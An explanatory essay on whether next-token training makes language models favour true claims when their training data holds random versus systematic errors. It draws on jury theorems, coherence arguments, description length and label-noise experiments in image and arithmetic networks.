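# Random versus systematic errors in training data and language models' preference for true claims

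## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models learn from very large collections of text that contradict themselves. A textbook, a forum post and a student's homework may answer the same question differently, and nobody marks beforehand which answer is right. Yet models often give the correct one, partly because correct answers are common and developers train models further on examples of good answers. Some researchers ask whether learning to predict text also, by itself, makes a model more likely to favor true claims, and whether this effect depends on the kind of mistakes in the text.

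Two documents in a language model's training data expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Both multiply out the bracket to get 6x + 15 − 4x, but one ends with the correct answer, 2x + 15, and the other with 2x + 11. Nothing in either document marks it as the better one. Which answer will the model favour when the exercise comes up again?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, built training corpora on this pattern. The exercise above is a representative example from a corpus of 5,000 problems, each of which appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on such text, so they had no other training data. "Truth" here means only that a derivation follows the rules of algebra.

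### How a model learns from text

Language models are trained on next-token prediction, which means taking a stretch of text and assigning a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words in most models, and single characters in Krestnikov's. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "She is excellent at her role as a". The training text may continue it with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", at different frequencies, and the model has to spread its probability over all of them.

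The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability ½ has a loss of one bit, and a token given probability ⅛ has a loss of three. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Krestnikov's main experiments used models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and some checks used models with up to about 3 billion, all far smaller than commercial systems.

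An answer usually spans several tokens. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a completion with probability 0.36. Longer answers have more factors, so they tend to be less probable whether or not they are right, which makes answers of different lengths harder to compare.

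All of this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then usually train the model on instructions and on rewards for good responses, which gives it a separate push toward correct answers. The puzzle is about pretraining, when the model is trained only to predict text.

### Random and systematic errors

The wrong answer 2x + 11 is a random error. The middle step was correct but the final number is wrong, and the answer could as well have been 2x + 19 or −2x + 15. A random error is a wrong answer drawn by chance from many possible ones, so nobody could predict it from the question. Krestnikov's program makes such errors by inserting one plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign or coefficient, at a randomly chosen step. On average, the program could produce about five and a half different wrong answers per problem in one corpus and about seventeen in another.

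Now suppose the second document's author believes that a(b + c) = ab + c, so the number outside the bracket multiplies only the first term inside. The author gets 6x + 5 − 4x, and then 2x + 5. Given 4(3x + 2) − 5x, the same author writes 7x + 2, where the correct answer is 7x + 8. These errors are systematic (also called "coherent" in the literature) because one false rule, applied the same way every time, produces them. A reader who had seen enough of this author's work could predict the author's wrong answer to a new problem. With random errors, the reader could learn that slips happen and roughly what they look like, but could not predict the next one, however much they read.

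Only the pattern of errors over many problems shows whether they are random or systematic, since a random slip could also have produced 2x + 5. The distinction does not depend on how common the errors are. Half of the solutions can be wrong in either case, and Krestnikov keeps the proportion equal so that only the structure of the errors differs.

### Frequency matching

What would an ideal predictor do with a corpus that is half wrong? Suppose half of the documents with our exercise end in 2x + 15 and half in 2x + 11, and write p for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The average loss per exercise, in bits, is

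L(p) = −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p).

This loss is smallest at p = ½, where it equals one bit. A model that put 90% on the correct answer would have a loss of about 1.74 bits, because it would incur a large loss on every document with the wrong answer. The best predictor of this corpus therefore gives half of its probability to the wrong answer. Frequency matching means giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text, with no preference for truth. If ten different wrong answers replace the single one, the optimal probability for the correct answer is still one half, and the ten wrong answers divide the other half among them.

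The result holds for text in general. Thrampoulidis writes the loss as the sum of two terms. One is the entropy of the training text, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows all the frequencies. The other measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those frequencies; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree for every context and every token. (A real model can approach this but not quite reach it, since it always leaves a sliver of probability on tokens that never occurred.)

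There is evidence that trained models come close. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that training should correct a model whose likely answers appear in the text less often than its probabilities imply, because scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. They use this to prove that well-calibrated models must make some errors even after learning from error-free text. They expect models trained on text with errors to copy many of those errors.

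*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studies contradiction in a tightly controlled setting. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two short biographies of each that differed in only one fact, such as the university the person attended. They used random words as university names so that a model's earlier training would not favor either answer. They then trained one copy of the language model GPT-2 XL on both biographies of each person and another copy on only one. Uncertainty about the answer fell steadily through the final stages of computation in the copy trained on one biography, but rose there in the copy trained on both, as probability moved onto competing answers. Three other models showed the same pattern. Frequency matching would predict this rise in uncertainty, but the rise does not show how evenly a model divides its probability between the two answers.

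A model prefers the truth if it gives correct answers a higher probability than their frequency in the training data would predict. The null is the score a model without this preference would get. If the corpus has one wrong solution for every correct one, the null for the probability of the correct answer is 50%. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the null is 20%, so a model that gave the correct answer a probability of 30% would show a preference for truth while being wrong most of the time.

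Such an excess could exist even though it makes the loss worse, because a small excess raises the loss only slightly. At p = 0.6, the loss in the example above is 1.03 bits against the minimum of 1, so training only weakly discourages the excess. The argument from frequencies also doesn't cover exercises that never occurred in the training text. For these, the model has no frequencies to match, so its answer depends on what it has learned from other exercises. Practice on one algebra problem helps with the next, whereas in the invented biographies, knowing one person's university doesn't help predict another's.

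### What people write and what is true

Frequency matching concerns what people write, which is different from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that continues a story about the coin should say "heads" as often as writers do, and writers may habitually say "heads" whatever the coin. If the model instead has to guess the next toss and be right as often as possible, it should say "heads" every time. Neither rate is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

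Text can be misleading even when nobody who wrote it is mistaken. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. When some people are mistaken, a model that matches how often claims appear in its training data repeats their mistakes. Wagner and Abend cite a survey of American adults in which about one in ten said that the Earth is flat. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would assert with full confidence that the Earth is flat in about a tenth of its conversations. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign the claim a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe it.

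One could try to get from the first kind of quantity to the second by always taking the most common answer. That works when most writers are right, or when those who are wrong give different answers. Otherwise it often fails. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) reports that polling many models, or one model many times, usually does not make answers more truthful on questions that are hard to check, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

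Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to build the distinction into the training data. Their system would store most documents as records of the form "author A wrote X", which are true even when X is false, and would treat "X is true" as a separate unknown whose probability the model must estimate. They assume that estimates of the facts will come to dominate, since one fact can explain what many sources say, but they note that this premise still needs testing. An ordinary language model does not make this separation. Its loss depends only on the next token, so any lean toward true claims must be a by-product of learning to predict what people wrote.

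### Three things that "prefers the truth" can mean

Suppose again that half of the solutions to a problem are correct, and that the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. Does it prefer the truth?

By total probability, the model does not prefer the correct answer. It assigns 50% to the correct answer and 50% to the wrong answers combined, the same split as in the training text. This comparison requires adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that could have occurred, which is the idea behind a measure called the family share.

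The same model looks strongly truthful when judged by ranking. Pair accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one sampled wrong answer. Here it is 100%, because the correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one. It would still be 100% if four solutions in five were wrong, provided the errors were scattered widely enough. With ten equally common wrong answers, for example, the correct answer would have a probability of 20% and each wrong one 8%. But if a single false rule produced all the errors in a corpus that is half wrong, the correct answer and its one rival would each have a probability of 50%, a tie. Pair accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50%, although the model matches the corpus frequencies in both cases.

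Users see only what the model generates, which can differ from the answer it ranks first. If the software picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability, half of the answers in the example are wrong. If it always takes the most likely next token (greedy decoding), scattered errors tend to disappear from the output. But greedy decoding can still go wrong when the correct answer ranks first. Suppose the correct answer, 2x + 15, has a probability of 40%, while 3x + 15 and 3x + 11 have 30% each. Answers that begin with a 3 then have a combined probability of 60%, so a model that writes one character at a time will begin with a 3 and get the problem wrong. A model may also lack the skill to generate a correct solution even if it can recognize one. The 86-million-parameter models that Krestnikov trained on random errors never generated a correct solution to a multi-step arithmetic problem,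 though models of that size can do well at telling a correct solution from a wrong one.

The hypothesis is that when errors in the training data are random, a model will favour correct answers more than their frequency alone would predict. The proposed reason is that one correct rule covers every problem, while the model has to learn each random error separately, so the correct rule has a shorter description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained in the data. When the errors are systematic, the false rule is about as short as the true one, so the advantage should disappear.

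## Why truth might win: the arguments from agreement and from compression

The idea that truth has an advantage over scattered error is much older than language models. Two versions of it depend on how many ways there are to be wrong. In the first, agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth because those who are right give the same answer, while those who are wrong can give many different ones. The second comes from information theory, where a single correct rule can shorten the description of the data by replacing a long list of separate answers.

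### Independent witnesses

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about groups that choose between two verdicts by majority vote. It assumes that the jurors' votes are independent and that every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three, 75% in a jury of 11, and 98% in a jury of 101. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased toward the truth. If each juror is right less than half of the time, larger juries are more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

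Condorcet's jurors have only one way to be wrong, but in 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered a case where there are many. Olsson (2003), in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his passage on unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But Lewis wrote that "this agreement is highly unlikely" unless the witnesses are telling the truth, because each false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. He compared it to drawing one marble at a time from a huge lot and getting the only white one every time.

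Suppose a question has one right answer and k wrong ones, and a listener initially considers all k + 1 equally likely. Each of n witnesses is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to give any of the k wrong answers.

Now all n witnesses give the same answer, A. If A is right, the probability of this is pⁿ. If some other particular answer is right, then every witness has made the same mistake, which has probability ((1 − p)/k)ⁿ. There are k of these other answers, so the odds that A is right are

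pⁿ ÷ [k × ((1 − p)/k)ⁿ] = kⁿ⁻¹ × (p/(1 − p))ⁿ.

If two witnesses are each right half of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, their agreement makes the odds 10 to 1 that they are right. A third witness who agrees raises the odds to 100 to 1. With only one possible wrong answer, the odds are even whether two or three witnesses agree, so agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Witnesses who are usually wrong can still establish the truth by agreeing, if their errors are scattered across many different answers. When three witnesses who are each right only 30% of the time agree, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favor of their answer if there are ten possible wrong answers, but about 13 to 1 against it if there is only one.

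Database researchers use the same model to decide between websites that disagree. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give each source a weight of kp/(1 − p), where p is the source's accuracy and k is the number of possible wrong answers, and multiply the weights of the sources that agree. In their example, three sources each name a different employer for a researcher called Carey, so a simple vote is a tie. But if the sources have accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and k = 5, their weights are about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, and the first source's answer is about 90% likely to be right. A source is useful in this model as long as it is more accurate than a blind guess, which has an accuracy of 1/(k + 1).

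Lewis thought the witnesses must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory of knowledge in 1985, replied that independence was enough, since with enough agreement truth-telling would become the only available explanation. The formula supports Lewis. A witness who guesses blindly has p = 1/(k + 1), and the odds are then 1/k for any number of witnesses, the same as before anyone spoke. Olsson proved this more generally in 2002, following an argument Michael Huemer made in 1997. Under the definitions of independence and of a worthless witness that the proof relies on, agreement can amplify a slight tendency to be right but cannot create one. Huemer later rejected those definitions, but they remain standard.

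### Copying and common causes

This argument depends mostly on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness only repeats the first, the second adds no evidence, and the odds fall from 10:1 back to even.

Occasional copying does much of the same damage. Suppose the second witness copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently. The odds that their shared answer is right become

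p[c + (1 − c)p] ÷ (1 − p)[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)/k].

If two sources are each right with probability p = 0.5, there are ten equally likely wrong answers, and neither source copies, the odds that an answer they share is true are 10:1. A 20% chance that one copied the other cuts those odds to 2.5:1, and a 50% chance cuts them to about 1.4:1. Adding more possible wrong answers doesn't help much, because copying soon becomes the most likely explanation for a shared mistake. With a 20% chance of copying, the odds stay below 3:1 however many wrong answers there are.

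Dong and colleagues show how copying can make a majority vote wrong. In their example, three sources list the employers of five researchers, and a majority vote identifies every employer correctly except Carey's, on which the sources tie. Adding two sources that copied from the least accurate of the three makes the vote wrong about three of the five researchers, although the new sources add no evidence.

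Shared mistakes are evidence of copying, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake when many are possible. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources both name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey. With 50 possible wrong answers, this shared error multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other by about 49. Sharing a correct answer is much weaker evidence, since accurate sources agree anyway. The method therefore depends on estimating which answers are false, but that requires estimating who copied, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two estimates until they settle. Training a language model to predict the next token includes no explicit step of this kind, and every copy of a mistake left in the training text adds to that mistake's frequency.

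People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. A secret ballot prevents jurors from influencing each other's votes, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the jurors have still seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and perhaps sat in the same hot room. If a witness lied convincingly, the jurors will tend to be wrong together. One can restore independence by considering only cases in which all these shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the influences mislead most jurors, and Condorcet's other assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the two assumptions almost never hold together in realistic decisions.

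Shared influences also make some wrong answers far more popular than others. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) gives the example of Australia's capital, which many people believe is Sydney rather than Canberra. This matters because it raises the chance that two mistaken people give the same wrong answer. That chance is 1/k when k wrong answers are equally popular, and otherwise it is the sum of the squares of their shares. If 80% of mistaken people say Sydney and the rest divide evenly among nine other cities, two mistaken people agree about 64% of the time, as if there were only about one and a half equally popular wrong answers instead of ten.

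### Claims that support one another

Lewis's witnesses all answer the same question, but claims about different questions can also support each other, which philosophers call coherence. Here are three claims about John: he was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. Each claim is more probable if the other two are true.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly applies the idea to language models in *AIs Want to Be Honest* (2026). He describes science as a web of facts in which a new claim has to fit everything already accepted, including facts from remote fields. Textbooks, maps and novels all imply that London is the capital of England, so a model trained on them gives that fact extra weight and can use it to evaluate other claims. "Truth itself is a coherent system," Kelly writes, and a false statement fits badly into it.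 On this view, a model that has learned how claims fit together should lean toward the true ones.

Kelly's evidence is mostly the output of Anthropic's model Claude in conversation, including statements that correct answers feel more coherent. These statements are weak support because models learn from people how to talk about such things. Developers also train Claude to be honest, as Kelly acknowledges. The London example doesn't separate coherence from frequency, since the texts that make the fact coherent also repeat it many times.

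An older objection from philosophers is that coherence alone can't show which system of beliefs is true, because for any coherent system there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it. A reader of Kelly's essay made much the same point with geocentrism. Most defenders of coherence answer by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to observation, so that a false system has to fit what people see as well as be coherent.

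Having to account for observations can make a false system harder to compress, but doesn't always. In the first version of his paper, Krestnikov distinguished false theories by how they go wrong. A theory that needs a new explanation for every failed prediction gets longer as observations accumulate, while one that is always wrong in the same simple way needs only one correction. For example, someone who computes a × b as a × (b − 1) always gets an answer that is too small by a, so a learner can store the false rule and its correction in little space.

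The word "coherent" also has a weaker meaning in research on training data than in philosophy. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c is regular, but it contradicts the rest of arithmetic. Applied to 2(1 + 1), it gives 3, but adding the numbers in the bracket first gives 4. The contradiction appears in a text only if someone works out the same expression both ways. If all the documents only multiply out the bracket, the false rule looks as regular as the true one.

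More coherent claims aren't always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses reporting them are independent and somewhat credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003 with two sets of three claims. Which set is likelier to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, the other is likelier at some level of reliability. Olsson showed in 2005 that, even with just two witnesses making the same claim, any measure whose value depends on the claim's probability will sometimes rank the cases wrongly.

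A small example shows how such a reversal can happen. Two witnesses name the same suspect, and each either knows the culprit or picks a suspect at random. Agreement on one of ten suspects is more striking than agreement on one of two, and it scores higher on some measures of coherence. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the culprit, two who agree are right 93% of the time with ten suspects and 90% of the time with two. But if each has only a 10% chance of knowing, they are right 33% of the time with ten suspects and 60% of the time with two. The larger pool makes a chance agreement rarer, but it also makes each suspect less likely to be guilty at the start.

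These theorems show that greater coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, but the two could still tend to go together. Olsson reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of claims was more likely to be true in most cases. Such a tendency would still be useful for text that contradicts itself, but whether it exists depends on how the errors arose.

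### Predicting text and compressing it

The compression argument begins with the equivalence between training loss and code length. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the best code for messages gives short codewords to probable messages and long ones to improbable messages. The ideal length for a message with probability P is −log₂ P bits. The training loss has the same formula, so the loss on an answer is the number of bits needed to encode that answer with the model's help. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states this in more technical terms.

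Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor. It lays out all possible texts along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. To send a text, the sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify a point within its stretch. A text with probability 1/8 occupies an eighth of the line, so about three digits are enough to find it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that the overhead is at most two bits for a whole text, and that a suitable compressor can be converted into a language model whose loss is no higher than the compressor's code length. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes.

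Whoever receives the compressed text needs the model to decode it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that, strictly speaking, the compressed size should include the bits needed to write down the model's parameters. Otherwise, a model that had memorized the whole text would seem to compress it to almost nothing.

Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length, from 1978, includes this cost. It says to choose the model M that minimizes

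L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D once the model is known. A rule that is too simple leaves a lot of data unexplained, and one that lists every case is itself too long. Ray Solomonoff had proposed a related theory of prediction in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and weights each by its length, so that one extra bit halves a program's weight. A program that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts with about a thousand times the weight.

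Ordinary training doesn't minimize Rissanen's total. The loss measures only the second part, and developers fix the number of parameters beforehand. The sender can leave out the parameters if the receiver trains an identical model on each piece of text as it arrives. The total message length is then the sum of the losses along the way, and patterns that a model learns quickly add little to this total. But the loss doesn't directly penalize complicated rules, so a preference for short ones has to come from the network's design or from the way training adjusts it.

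### A thousand problems, in bits

A training corpus might contain 1,000 algebra problems, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly in separate documents. How many bits would it take to write down the 2,000 answers for a reader who already has the problems?

The correct answers take few bits to describe because they all follow from the rules of algebra. Suppose that stating these rules takes 100 bits.

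If the errors are random and each problem has 16 equally likely wrong answers, specifying which one appears takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For 1,000 wrong answers, that is 4,000 bits, plus perhaps 100 bits to describe the kinds of slip that occur. If a single false rule produced all the errors, stating that rule in about 100 bits is enough to reproduce all 1,000 wrong answers.

| What has to be written down | Random errors | One false rule |
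|---|---|---|
| The rules of algebra | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| The kinds of slip, or the false rule | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Which wrong answer each problem received | 4,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether each text is right or wrong | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Total | 6,200 bits | 2,200 bits |

The difference grows with the corpus. With a million problems, the random errors would take four million bits to specify, while the false rule would still take about 100. In this sense, scattered error is harder to compress than truth. The argument closely resembles the one about witnesses. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right half of the time, and there are 16 equally likely wrong answers. If they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right, because two wrong witnesses would give the same answer only one time in 16. Specifying a random error takes four bits for the same reason, since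 it means picking out one of 16 wrong answers, and 16 is 2⁴.

The last row before the total is the same in both columns, which shows a gap in the argument. A reader who knows both the true rule and the false one still can't tell which the next document will follow, so each document needs one more bit to mark it as right or wrong. (A reader who kept track of which version of each problem had already appeared could save half of these bits.) Understanding algebra better doesn't remove the need for this information, because some documents follow the true rule and others follow the false one.

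Because of that bit, an ideal predictor still matches the frequencies in the corpus. With random errors, a correct answer takes one bit and a particular wrong answer takes 1 + 4 = 5 bits, which correspond to probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p and divides the rest evenly among the 16 wrong ones, the average code length per document is the loss L(p) from the exercise with two answers, plus ½ × 4 = 2 bits for the scattered errors. Those two bits don't depend on p, so the average is still lowest at p = 1/2. Random errors make the corpus harder to compress, but an ideal predictor still gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 50%.

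The witness argument has a similar gap. Witnesses help a listener find out a fact, but a language model has to predict what the next witness will say. Someone who knew that 2x + 15 was correct would still expect half of the documents to give a different answer. Neither answer is more common, since each problem has one document with the correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The only agreement is between problems, where the same algebra explains all the correct answers, but a false rule can also explain all the incorrect ones.

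### From cheap to preferred

The correct rule compresses better, but something else has to make a model prefer it for that reason. There are several candidates, and they would have different effects.

Real models have too little capacity to store everything. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, argue that training keeps only the information relevant to a model's objective and discards the rest. A thousand arbitrary wrong answers would be natural to discard. But forgetting which error belongs to which problem isn't enough to make a model favor the truth, because it can still give half of its probability to errors in general. It would also have to represent the form of errors imprecisely. For example, if a model spreads this half evenly over 32 wrong forms, of which only 16 ever occur, the real errors get a quarter of the probability.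 The correct answer still has one half, which is two thirds of the probability on answers that the corpus could contain. Limited capacity can also work against the truth, if the model fails to learn the algebra.

The order of learning could also matter. Correct documents reinforce each other because they all push the parameters toward the same rule, while random errors push toward different answers and partly cancel out. A model might therefore learn the algebra before it learns how the errors are distributed, and if training ended at that point, it would favor correct answers. When the errors all follow one false rule, the wrong documents reinforce each other too, so the model doesn't tend to learn the correct rule first.

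A preference for correct answers could also appear on new problems, depending on how the model learned the errors. If it memorized each error as an exception to the rule, it would have no exception for a new problem and would have to apply the rule. But if it learned the overall error rate of the corpus, in which half of the answers are wrong, it would give wrong answers half of the probability on new problems too.

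Finally, software can choose the model's top answer without changing the model's probabilities. This helps when errors are scattered, but not when they follow a single false rule. If errors are spread randomly over 16 wrong answers, an ideal predictor's top answer stays correct until the share of correct documents falls to 1/17, or about 6%, which is the accuracy of a blind guess among the 17 answers.

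### Three predictions

Krestnikov turned the compression argument into predictions, which he then tested on trained models. He wrote the total description length of a corpus with two sources of answers as

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z) + Σ L(aᵢ | its source).

T₁ is the correct system of rules and T₂ is the alternative. L(z) is the length of the description of which source produced each text, and the sum adds up the lengths needed to encode each answer aᵢ once its source is known. The formula expresses the rows of the table in general form. It describes an idealized learner that minimizes the total length, and Krestnikov presents it as the reasoning behind his experiments, not as a theorem about how networks train.

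He predicted that if the errors are random, so that T₂ is just a collection of independent wrong answers, the correct answers should together receive more probability than the wrong ones, even if both are equally common in the text. If the errors follow one coherent false rule, T₂ is about as short as T₁, so correct and wrong answers that are equally common should receive about the same probability.

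The remaining prediction concerns several competing false rules. Suppose there are four, each as short as the true one, and one is picked at random for each problem. Stating the rules takes only 400 bits. But the reader also has to know which rule produced each wrong answer, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per problem, or 2,000 bits for the corpus. The total is 4,500 bits, between the 2,200 for one false rule and the 6,200 for random errors. Krestnikov expected the wrong answers to lose again with several rules, even though each rule is orderly on its own.

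The extra description length comes from specifying which wrong answer each problem receives. If the wrong answers are chosen at random, a learner has to encode the choice separately for every problem. If the choice follows a simple pattern, such as one false rule for problems that begin with an even number and another for the rest, a learner that finds the pattern can predict every wrong answer. The two rules then amount to one slightly longer rule.

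## Scattered errors that networks average away, 2016 to 2025

About a decade before Krestnikov's experiments, researchers were training networks on data full of mistakes. Most worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck", and learn from pictures that people have labeled. People mislabel pictures, so it mattered whether a network would learn their mistakes too.

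### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so nothing in a picture could predict its label. The networks still learned the labels, and several reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas the best network trained on the true labels got 89% right. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings to make this easier.

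This is a problem for the simplest version of the compression argument, in which a network ignores scattered errors because it lacks the capacity to store them. These networks had plenty of capacity. They also trained repeatedly on the same pictures and wrong labels, which makes memorizing much easier than it is for a language model that trains on most documents only once.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, right and wrong. Accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, but it stayed above chance until all the labels were random. The networks were evidently learning the remaining pattern and memorizing the rest. What they memorized didn't carry over to new pictures in any consistent way. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained to memorize the same random labels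 agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied when networks learn patterns and when they memorize errors. They randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new, correctly labeled images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as it memorized the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. Stopping training at the peak would therefore leave a network that had learned the digits but few of the errors. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also slowed memorization of random labels without much harm to learning from real ones.

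Networks don't always learn correct labels first, though. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, on both arithmetic problems and MNIST. They computed each update from the whole training set at once, and suggest that a wrong label then affects the parameters more than a correct one does. If truth has an advantage because networks learn correct labels first, that advantage could therefore vary with the training method.

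### A hundred random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much noise a classifier can tolerate by keeping a fixed set of correctly labeled images and adding more and more copies with random labels. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every clean one, their best network still identified 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels per clean one, accuracy was about 85%. On ImageNet, with 5 per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time.

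The MNIST result is possible because the correct label is still the most common one, even though nearly 90% of the labels are wrong. A random label is correct one time in ten, so each image has on average 11 correct labels out of 101, and 10 labels for each of the nine wrong digits. A network that matched these frequencies exactly would give the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%, so its top answer would always be right. The experiment scored only top answers, so frequency matching is enough to explain the result, without any further preference for truth. The result does show that training can pick up a very small difference in frequency.

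Real mistakes are rarely uniform, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. They used MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Under uniform noise, that gives each digit about three correct labels and two of each wrong label. They then made one wrong label gradually more common until it tied with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were nearly tied. Choosing a wrong label that networks easily confuse with the right one made little difference. They stopped at the tie, so they didn't test a wrong label that outnumbered the correct one.

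Rolnick and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the cancellation described earlier, in which random errors push the parameters in different directions. Training computes each update from a batch of examples, so if this explanation is right, larger batches should help, and they did. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, more noise didn't reduce accuracy. With ordinary batches, noisier data required more correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

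Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K classes, unlimited data and uniform errors, suitable networks reach the best achievable accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where the labels are no more accurate than blind guesses. This is the same threshold as for the witnesses in the previous section.

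### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Later experiments used arithmetic because it's hard to say what the rule is in a photograph. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 positions, so 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 9,409 possible problems. In a typical run, they trained a small network on half of them, with the answers to 35% of that half replaced by random numbers. Without any measures against memorizing, the network learned both the rule and the exceptions. It scored nearly 100% on its training data, including the wrong answers, and nearly 100% on the problems left out of training.

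Doshi and colleagues could tell the two apart because mathematicians can write down a network that solves this task exactly. In that solution the weights of each neuron (a single computing unit of the network) rise and fall in a regular wave. For every neuron they therefore split its weights into waves of different frequencies, with amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on, and computed

IPR = Σ aᵢ⁴ ÷ (Σ aᵢ²)².

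The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 when all frequencies contribute equally. The neurons formed two groups, one with high IPR and one with low.

To find out what each group of neurons does, they removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the neurons with the lowest IPR, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized but still solved new problems. When they started with those with the highest IPR, it kept the memorized wrong answers but could no longer solve new problems.

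With enough weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, the low-IPR neurons almost disappeared. The network then gave the correct answer to the corrupted training problems, although its training data contained only a wrong answer for each of them. Its accuracy on the training data fell to about 65%, the share of labels that were right, while its accuracy on new problems was 100%.

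Matching the answer frequencies for each problem would have given the wrong answers here. The network instead followed a rule it had learned from other problems, which is close to what the compression argument predicts. Weight decay acts somewhat like a penalty on complicated rules, which the training loss lacks. With too little data or too many wrong labels, the network memorized everything and learned no rule, and with too much weight decay it lost the rule as well. With ample data, the network made some corrections even without weight decay.

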